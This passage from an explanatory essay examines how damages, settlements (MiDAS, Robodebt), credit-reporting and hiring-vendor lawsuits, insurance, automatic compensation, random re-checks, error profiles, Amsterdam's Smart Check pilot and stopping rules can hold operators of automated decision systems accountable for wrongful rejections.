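Damages can also make the agency too reluctant to withhold payment. An award of £25,000 will lead more people to sue. If one in ten of those wrongly denied payment now recovers that amount, the agency pays an average of £2,500 in damages per mistake, and its threshold for withholding payment rises to a 72% chance of fraud. It would then pay a claimant who was 60% likely to be a fraudster, which is a poor use of public money.

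American courts seldom allow multipliers this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A multiplier of 50 would require punitive damages of 49 times the compensation. An earlier case, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), said higher ratios may be justified when the financial loss is small or the injury is hard to detect. Many automated errors fit that description, but a judge may not agree.

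The arbitration clause in *Concepcion* also included a multiplier, a payment of at least $7,500 to any customer who won more from the arbitrator than AT&T had offered. AT&T could avoid this payment by offering the full $30.22 to the few customers who complained.

### What Michigan and Australia paid

Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to people whom MiDAS had falsely accused of unemployment fraud. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan, and their lawyer said all would receive more than they had lost. People who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantially more.

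Those 3,200 people were only about 8% of the 40,000 usually said to have been victims, partly because of a deadline. According to the State of Michigan, a 2019 ruling limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit. By March 2015, MiDAS had been accusing people for well over a year. In July 2022 the state's highest court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution, and the state settled within three months.

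If 8% of victims recover damages and their losses are typical, the multiplier formula sets those damages at 12.5 times each person's loss. The class members received somewhat more than they lost. Michigan had also refunded $20.8 million before the settlement, partly to people outside the class, but those refunds only returned money the agency had taken.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts the government had already promised. The government did not admit liability, as Doraisamy (2021) reports in *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. Almost a third of the 648,000 class members were offered no payment, according to Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*.

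The legal basis of the claim helps explain the size of the settlement. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* describes it as a claim for unjust enrichment, which concerns money the government had wrongly obtained. The court called the additional negligence claims "something of a distraction". The case was therefore mostly about the government's gains, and much less about the harm its mistakes had done to people.

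Gordon Legal appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement didn't take into account. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

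| Payment | Total | People | Average | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS refunds | $20.8 million | About 40,000 accused | $520 | Money the agency had taken, averaged over everyone accused |
| MiDAS settlement | $20 million | About 3,200 | $6,250 | Financial losses and some further harm, before any legal fees |
| Robodebt refunds | A$751 million | 381,000 | A$1,970 | Money the government had collected |
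| First Robodebt settlement | A$112 million | Nearly 400,000 | A$280 | Compensation on top of refunds, before legal costs |
| Second Robodebt settlement | A$475 million | About 125,000 | A$3,800 | Further compensation, with legal costs paid separately |

The second Robodebt settlement is more than four times as large as the first, so evidence of what officials knew appears to have greatly increased the victims' compensation. An operator that can keep such evidence out of court has a strong financial reason to do so.

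People had to register by 6 March 2026 to get any of the new money, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 did, less than a third of the 433,000 people with illegitimate debts. Because the total was fixed, the low number of registrations increased each person's share without reducing what the government paid.

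AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This seems to be the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.76 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect. Compensation alone comes to A$587 million, or about A$1,360 for each of the 433,000 people. That has to cover years of worry and debt collectors' calls, as well as any financial loss beyond the refund.

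### Credit reports and high volume

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires credit bureaus and background-check companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Courts have had to decide how much checking is reasonable when a firm handles millions of entries a day.

*Sarver v. Experian* (2004) began when a bank refused Lloyd Sarver credit because his Experian report wrongly linked some of his accounts to a bankruptcy. Sarver argued that Experian should have suspected an error, because the report listed other accounts as open and current and contained no court record of a bankruptcy. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for Experian. The company processed more than 50 million updates a day, and the court thought examining each one would be enormously expensive. It held that Experian could rely on its sources unless it had reason to know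 of a wider problem.

The court was right that nobody could read 50 million updates a day. But the harm from errors grows with volume too, and Sarver had pointed to a mismatch that software might have found without anyone reading his file. And if a firm isn't liable until it learns of a wider problem, it has a reason not to look for one. Sarver's case did have weaknesses, since he hadn't sent Experian the details it requested or proved that the error had harmed him.

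*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had left out an inexpensive check. TransUnion sold businesses an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The company compared only first and last names, although comparing dates of birth would have cleared many people who shared a name with someone on the list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after one of these alerts, and his wife had to buy it instead.

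A jury awarded more than $60 million to 8,185 people, or about $7,300 each, and an appeals court cut this to about $4,900 each. The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue in federal court over the false alert, because TransUnion had sent only 1,853 people's reports to businesses during the period in question. The majority compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, which harms nobody. At $4,900 each, damages for the 1,853 would be about $9 million.

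This limit need not weaken the incentive much. If unsent alerts do no harm, an operator that pays in full for every false alert it sends already bears the full cost of its mistakes. But few victims normally sue, and the class action was a rare chance to make TransUnion pay for many errors at once.

Justice Thomas, who dissented, described how little TransUnion had changed after losing an earlier case over the same product. A jury found against the company in 2007, and a court upheld an award of $150,000 to one woman, Sandra Cortez. TransUnion still didn't compare dates of birth, but it began calling people a "potential match" instead of a match. A single award of that size may have cost the company less than improving the product would have.

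The FCRA makes some lawsuits easier by letting people recover damages without proving a loss. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* puts these damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, but wilfulness can be hard to prove. Law360's *9th Circ. Wipes Out $140M Class Verdict Against CenturyLink* reports that an appeals court threw out the verdict because the internet provider had reasonably interpreted the law when it pulled customers' credit reports.

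Victims can more easily get compensation when they can trace their losses to one obvious fault. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error caused Equifax, another credit bureau, to send lenders inaccurate scores. Equifax has agreed to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Losses are harder to trace when a filter has always been slightly too strict, because there is no distinct period of error to investigate.

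### When a vendor supplies the system

Making vendors liable can lead to improvements that no single operator would pay for. Suppose 100 employers use the same software, and a £1 million improvement would prevent 100 wrongful rejections at each of them. If each wrongful rejection costs the liable party £500, one employer would save £50,000, far less than the improvement costs. A vendor liable for all 10,000 would save £5 million. But employers often choose the software's settings, and making only the vendor liable would give them little reason to choose carefully.

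In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. At that stage she had decided only that the allegation was plausible, although Mondaq presents her decision as a finding that Workday was an agent.

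Lin mostly ruled against Workday again in June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That ruling lets applicants challenge practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally.

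More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse class status for the wider claims, which could cover millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday says it makes no hiring decisions and that its tools consider only qualifications. Each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, so Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 applicants. They reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

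That last argument is a good reason not to infer discrimination from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Showing that would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features, which applicants can't do from their own emails. Workday said the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age either, because the data Workday had handed over didn't include applicants' ages.

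Even a complete victory for Mobley would leave most wrongful rejections without a remedy. The case is about discrimination, and a tool that rejected good applicants from every group at the same rate would not break the laws against it.

In January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another hiring vendor, arguing that its assessments are consumer reports under the FCRA. They say that Eightfold compiled their data without the notice and consent the law requires, a claim that doesn't depend on discrimination. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold's software predicts whether people will suit a job and labels them with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads the application. If the FCRA applies, applicants could see this information and dispute mistakes in it.

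Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argues that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies collecting data without people's knowledge. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide whether a decades-old law about credit files applies to hiring software. The claim was still undecided as of October, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

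If Eightfold loses, a class of one million applicants could recover between $100 million and $1 billion, at $100 to $1,000 each. To get these damages, they would have to prove that Eightfold broke the law wilfully, and Eightfold's reading of an old statute may be reasonable enough to protect it. The limit in *Ramirez* applies only in federal court. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's courts disagree about whether FCRA plaintiffs need a concrete injury. Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, so the outcome may depend partly on which court hears it.

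Europe is also extending vendors' liability, but mainly for other kinds of harm. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so someone who lost only a job or a benefit would need another legal basis for a claim.

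### Whether public bodies respond to damages

A company's owners bear the cost of the damages it pays, but when a public body pays, the cost falls on taxpayers, including the people it wronged. In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the law professor Daryl Levinson argues that governments respond to political incentives, not to financial ones as firms do. Officials may care more about a small bill that causes a scandal than about a large one that few voters notice.

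Governments took years to pay, which supports his view. A later governor's administration settled the MiDAS case, and the victims' cheques were due in 2024, more than eight years after the automatic accusations stopped. Much of the cost of Robodebt also came years after officials chose the method.

However, American states' response to the new charges for food assistance errors is strong evidence that governments react to financial penalties. Those charges are far larger than most damages, are imposed every year and follow a published formula. Damages might have more effect on public bodies if they were awarded as quickly and predictably. Taking them from the agency's own budget would make managers notice, but it could also leave the agency with fewer staff to prevent further mistakes.

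Lawsuits can change a public body's conduct in other ways. Deanna Amato's case led the Australian government to admit that Robodebt was unlawful before any court had ordered it to compensate the class. A ruling that stops a practice helps people who never sue, and it works even if officials don't care how much compensation costs.

### Insurance for algorithmic errors

An operator that insures itself against damages may stop trying to avoid them. If it pays a premium of £100,000 a year whether it wrongs 1,000 people or 5,000, the insurance removes its reason to be careful. An insurer can restore that reason by charging careless operators more or by insisting on precautions.

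Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose an insurance contract that requires the software to use a particular threshold. An insurer can check this more easily than it can check a doctor's judgement, because software applies the same threshold every time. Their method chooses the threshold that minimises the average loss in the worst scenarios. In a case study of breast cancer detection, a threshold chosen for accuracy made those losses 77% higher in routine screening and 297% higher in diagnostic use. Firms with badly set thresholds gained most from the insurance, while some whose thresholds were already fairly close to the required one lost from a strict requirement.

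These results come from a model that assumes the insurer can observe and enforce the threshold, and that covers losses that lead to claims. A missed cancer costs close to $1 million per litigated case, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care, so the insurer has good reason to want more women flagged. An insurer covering wrongful benefit refusals would want fewer flags, but only to the extent that claimants sue. If one in 50 recovers £500, each mistake costs the insurer £10 on average, and its premiums will give the agency little more reason to be careful than the lawsuits did.

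### A fixed payment for each error

An operator could instead pay a fixed sum to everyone it discovers it has wronged, without requiring a lawsuit or proof of loss. Under a voluntary scheme that the regulator Ofcom launched in 2019, participating British telecoms companies already compensate customers automatically when a repair is late or an engineer misses an appointment.

Suppose 1,000 claimants each lose £500 to a wrongful refusal. If one in 50 sues successfully and the court multiplies their damages by 50, 20 people get £25,000 each. If instead half the mistakes come to light and the agency automatically pays £1,000 for each, 500 people are compensated. The agency pays £500,000 either way, but automatic payments reach 25 times as many people and need far less legal work.

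Having to pay modest compensation to wrongly suspended families might have changed how HMRC ran its child benefit checks. Giving a month's notice before suspending anyone would have cost about £1.6 million. If HMRC had owed £150 to each of the 14,400 eligible families whose payments it stopped, it would have paid about £2.2 million, rather than the £3,200 it actually paid in compensation. Notice would then have been cheaper if it prevented at least three-quarters of the wrongful suspensions.

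A flat sum overpays people who barely noticed the mistake and underpays people who lost a home. People with large losses should therefore keep the right to sue for the rest. A daily payment would reflect how long someone went without money and give the operator a reason to correct mistakes quickly. Neither kind of payment would help most rejected job applicants, because nobody knows which of them the employer should have interviewed.

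Automatic payments also make it expensive to admit a mistake. An operator that owes £1,000 for every decision it reverses has a reason to reject good appeals and to avoid looking for unreported errors. To prevent this, someone independent of the operator would have to judge which decisions were wrong, including some that nobody had appealed.

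## Random re-checks, published error rates and rules for stopping a system

Lawsuits and automatic payments both depend on someone finding out which decisions were wrong. The most direct way is a random re-check, in which careful staff decide a random sample of cases again.

### How a random re-check works

The checker draws cases at random from all the operator's decisions, including approvals and unappealed rejections. Staff who had no part in the original decisions then decide each case again, without seeing the software's score or the first result. They also gather missing evidence, for example by phoning the claimant or asking an employer for payslips. The checker counts wrongful rejections and missed cases separately and publishes both.

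Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year and rejects 30,000 of them. It re-checks 1,000 of the rejections and finds that 80, or 8%, were wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The agency therefore wrongly rejected between about 1,900 and 2,900 people. Appeals alone could leave a range of 8% to 98%. At £20 each, the re-checks cost £20,000, or 2 pence for each of the million decisions.

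The margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the agency re-checks, not on how many it decides, so a small operator pays more per decision. At 10,000 decisions a year, the same spending would come to £2 per decision. Comparing groups also takes a bigger sample. If only 100 of the 1,000 people sampled belonged to a minority, the margin for that group would be about 5 points.

Missed cases are harder to count because they are usually a small share of a large number of approvals. If 1% of the agency's 970,000 approvals were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten mistakes. The estimated total could then range from about 3,700 to 15,700. An agency that needs a more precise estimate has to sample more approvals.

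### Re-checking refused unemployment claims

American unemployment agencies already re-check refusals under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) describes as a weekly audit of paid and denied claims. The programme covers 52 agencies, according to the Department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. Each agency takes separate samples of refusals based on applicants' past earnings, how they left their jobs, and whether they still qualify.

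The samples are small. A Department of Labor example report for an imaginary state has about 130 completed cases for each kind of refusal. One wrongful refusal rate in it is nearly 12%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. A state with results like these would know it had a problem, but it couldn't tell whether a rise from 10% to 13% the next year was real. Halving the margin would take about four times as many cases.

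The improper payment rate, the best-known figure for unemployment insurance, leaves out wrongful refusals, as does the payment error rate for food assistance. It counts only overpayments and underpayments, as the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* explains. The federal government calculates wrongful refusal rates separately, and the Department's *UIPL 01-26* set a deadline of 1 December 2025 for sending each state its latest rates.

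People outside the agencies can use these figures. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from an American workers' rights group, explains how to judge the severity of a state's wrongful refusals, trace their source and review the state's response. The Department of Labor has used the same data to argue that unclear forms contribute to wrongful refusals. The programme is good evidence that agencies can measure these errors routinely, but much weaker evidence that measuring them reduces them, since a state can get a bad result and change nothing.

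### Requiring an operator to explain its errors

Cofone and Strandburg propose that a suspicious pattern of errors should oblige the operator to justify its system or disclose more about it. They treat operators as imperfect agents, who act on the public's behalf but may neglect its interests when their work is hard to observe. An operator may spend too little on accuracy because outsiders can't tell how easily it could do better, and it may work hardest on the errors that people notice. Their example is PredPol, a crime prediction system whose predictions were wrong at least 99.4% of the time. Police departments would complain if it missed a crime but not if it raised a false alarm.

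A benefit agency is easy to see as the public's agent, but an employer might say that it works for its owners. Cofone and Strandburg answer that discrimination and consumer laws give private firms public duties, making them the public's agents for certain purposes. A legislature that rejected this theory could still adopt the proposal because wrongful rejections harm people.

They would require operators making socially important decisions to publish an error profile, which gives the rates of both kinds of error for everyone and for each significant group. What happens next depends on the pattern:

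| Error pattern | What it suggests | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | The operator probably took care | Little further disclosure for the sake of accountability |
| Many errors of both kinds | Neglect, unless a rough first sort is good enough | A justification, and usually extensive disclosure |
| A moderate number of both kinds, evenly balanced | A fair compromise or underinvestment | Closer scrutiny if the people screened have little influence |
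| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | A deliberate preference, or a failure to consider the imbalance | A justification, with enough disclosure to test it |
| A moderate number, with more or harsher errors for one group | Neglect or bias | A justification, then more disclosure if it is unconvincing |

The operator can overcome the presumption against it with a good explanation. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that policymakers might ban a system with no error profile until it has one.

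A law based on this proposal would have to define what counts as an imbalance. In the first worked example, the agency flagged 19,800 honest claims and missed 1,000 frauds, so wrongful flags outnumbered missed cases by about 20 to one. But it flagged only 2% of honest claims and missed 10% of frauds. The system looks harsh judged by the number of errors and lenient judged by the error rates. Operators should publish both the numbers and the rates, along with the harm each kind of error does, because an operator free to choose would pick the more flattering comparison.

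### Gaming and trade secrets

Operators often object that disclosure would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can also use the information to correct a mistake or become better qualified. They define gaming as only strategic behaviour that wins someone an undeserved approval.

They argue that accurate systems are usually hard to game. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. Hardly anyone will fake five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, while many people will fake a single ten-hour stint, which is a poor test of devotion anyway. The exception is an accurate sign that people can easily change. Police might identify gang members by watching a hideout, but the gang could move as soon as it found out.

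When a system wrongly flags many people and wrongly clears many others, someone who adapts to it is about as likely to be correcting a mistake as cheating, so the risk of gaming is a poor reason to keep the system secret. In the difficult cases in between, an operator could publish the factors people can't change and show the rest only to a regulator or an independent auditor. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret system is sometimes the best available.

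The owner of an inaccurate system has a weak claim to trade secrecy because the system contains little innovation worth protecting. The claim is stronger if the system is accurate, but the owner can still reveal where the training data came from and what the system is meant to predict. A court can also limit disclosure to the other side's lawyers and experts.

A criminal would learn little from an overall rate of missed fraud, but could use a rate for each type of claim to choose which type to try. The claim that error profiles pose no legitimate gaming concern therefore goes too far. An agency could publish detailed figures on its wrongful rejections and give those on missed fraud only to its auditor.

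### Testing the system and its reviewers before use

Green would require a public agency to publish a written justification for a system and show that it works before using it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the software would play a smaller role when the decision required more individual judgement or the evidence for the software's accuracy was weaker.

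Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would have to test them with the software. He suggests quick experiments with ordinary people, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who would do the work and continued monitoring after launch. None of the policies he surveyed in 2022 required such a test before launch. The plan would then need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

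This is a proposal. The Cambridge rule is a precedent for the approval stage, but it is not evidence that approval reduces errors. Public approval may protect some groups better than others, since voters might readily approve a harsh system for people suspected of benefit fraud. The required tests would help those people more than public approval would, because the tests could reveal how many honest claimants the reviewers failed to clear.

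### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of this testing on Smart Check, a welfare fraud model it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers had been deciding which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted software that would send fewer people to investigators and be right about a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

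The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on so many suspicious cases can easily flag too many ordinary ones.

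The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

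Even these results depended on the choice of measure. In one set of figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly investigated. After it reweighted the cases in the training data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

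In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. It was now also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which would rule out a direct comparison. The pilot may also have been too small to measure gaps between groups. If it included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged about 15% of them, a 22% relative gap between the two groups' rates would not be statistically significant.

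Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with "enormous bias". Some of the team reasonably wanted another year to improve it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold of 0.56, though not the new bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

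An indifferent operator would hardly have run these tests or acted on the results. But the city gave the people affected and their representatives little say. In March 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

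Wrongful investigations continued after Amsterdam ended the pilot. The city went back to relying on caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

### Registers and impact assessments

A public register lists the systems that agencies use, and an impact assessment sets out a system's risks before its launch. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes Smart Check in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*. The entry explains the model's purpose and data and lists three assessments covering privacy, human rights and ethics.

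The entry lists the system as "out of use" but still states that the model can pick out applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It gives no pilot results, although the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project. Anyone who relied on the entry would think that Amsterdam had abandoned a successful system. Other entries in the register may be more accurate, but this one shows that an operator can fill in the form and leave out the most important result.

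Impact assessments have a similar weakness, because they record what the operator expects. HMRC's assessment of its child benefit checks, for example, rated the harm to families as minimal. Amsterdam's assessments were more thorough but still didn't predict how the model would behave in the pilot. After a few months, an agency should have to compare its assessment's predictions with the measured error rates.

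Voluntary testing is patchy. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be registered, but registration alone won't show how often they are wrong.

### When the re-check is wrong too

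In a re-check, the second decision counts as correct, even though it is sometimes wrong. Suppose 8% of an agency's rejections are wrong, and its checkers catch 90% of those mistakes but also overturn 5% of the correct rejections. They will report an error rate of 11.8%, made up of 7.2% from real mistakes (8% × 0.9) and 4.6% from correct rejections they overturned (92% × 0.05). The checkers' mistakes raise the reported rate by 3.8 percentage points, more than twice the sampling margin, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

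The problem is worst where the rules are vague. Amsterdam admitted that its label for suspicious applications was open to interpretation. Two checkers could independently decide some of the same cases, and the agency could publish how often they disagreed. If they disagreed about a third of the cases, a reported 8% error rate would not be credible.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that operators who call their error rates unknowable can usually estimate them from a sample of intensive reviews or later outcomes. They also want operators to publish how decisions are distributed across groups, which doesn't require judging who was right. That could reveal unequal treatment, but not the number of mistakes.

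Checkers may also depend on the operator for their pay or their data. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the operator's favour. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary can develop interests of its own and that the source of an auditor's funding needs attention. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor, drawing the sample itself and charging the operator a fee.

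Access to data is harder to fix. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but they couldn't rule it out. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own results exactly. A regulator with the legal power to inspect individual files would not have to rely on the operator's calculations.

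### Rules for stopping a system

A stopping rule sets a limit in advance and specifies what will happen if the operator exceeds it. One version caps the number of new cases until the results are good enough, as HMRC did when it restarted its child benefit checks at 50 enquiries a week. Another sets a maximum rate of wrongful rejection and suspends the system when a re-check finds a higher rate.

The maximum error rate has to allow for chance. Suppose it is 10% and the agency re-checks 200 rejections a month. If the system's true error rate is 8%, the agency will still find more than 20 mistakes about one month in eight, so a rule that stopped the system each time would probably halt an acceptable system within a year. A rule that required at least 28 mistakes would almost never stop that system, but would stop one with a 20% error rate in about 99% of months. It would be slow to detect an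 error rate of 12%.

In 2025, about 60% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible. If the early cases were typical, promptly re-checking 50 of them would have found about 30 mistakes, and almost certainly a higher error rate than the pilot's 39%. HMRC could then have paused after a few hundred suspensions instead of nearly 24,000.

Medicare has had a rule of this kind since 2015. It pays private contractors, called recovery auditors, a share of the overpayments they recover from hospitals and doctors. Providers had complained that contractors faced no penalty when many of their decisions were overturned, according to *RAC program improvements* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. According to its *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017), CMS responded by requiring each contractor to keep its reversal rate below 10% at the first appeal and its accuracy at 95% or higher.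 If too many of a contractor's decisions are reversed, CMS can reduce the number of records it may request or halt some of its reviews.

The contractors also have a financial reason to be careful. RACmonitor's *Who is Auditing the RACs?* reports that a contractor earns a higher fee if its reversal rate is below 10%. According to *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program*, by the hospital trade group FAH, contractors also receive no fee until the second level of appeal is over.

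CMS has enforced the rule at least sometimes. LaPointe, a trade journalist, reports that some contractors had to review fewer claims in fiscal 2018 because they had missed the accuracy target. But RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that contractors denied 35,000 claims in 2019, and that providers appealed almost 20,000 of those denials and won 56% of the appeals at least in part. One contractor, Performant, lost more than 91% of the appeals over its home health and hospice denials.

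These figures overstate the breach somewhat, because the 10% limit excludes denials for missing documents and claims that the provider corrected during the appeal. But the successful appeals alone amount to nearly a third of all denials, so either the exclusions removed most of those appeals from the count or CMS let some contractors far exceed the limit. The figures also don't show whether the rule reduced mistakes, since contractors might have done worse without it.

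Medicare's rule also depends on people appealing. Hospitals have billing departments and lawyers, and providers appealed more than half of denials in 2019. Patients appealed only 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage. A similar rule for benefit claimants or job applicants would need to use random re-checks instead of appeals.

A stopping rule must also cover what happens to people while the system is off. If an agency stops processing claims, honest applicants wait for money they need. The agency would usually do less harm by suspending only the automated refusals and continuing to pay existing claimants, while staff handle the most suspicious cases by hand. That could let some fraud through, so the agency should also measure missed cases during the suspension.
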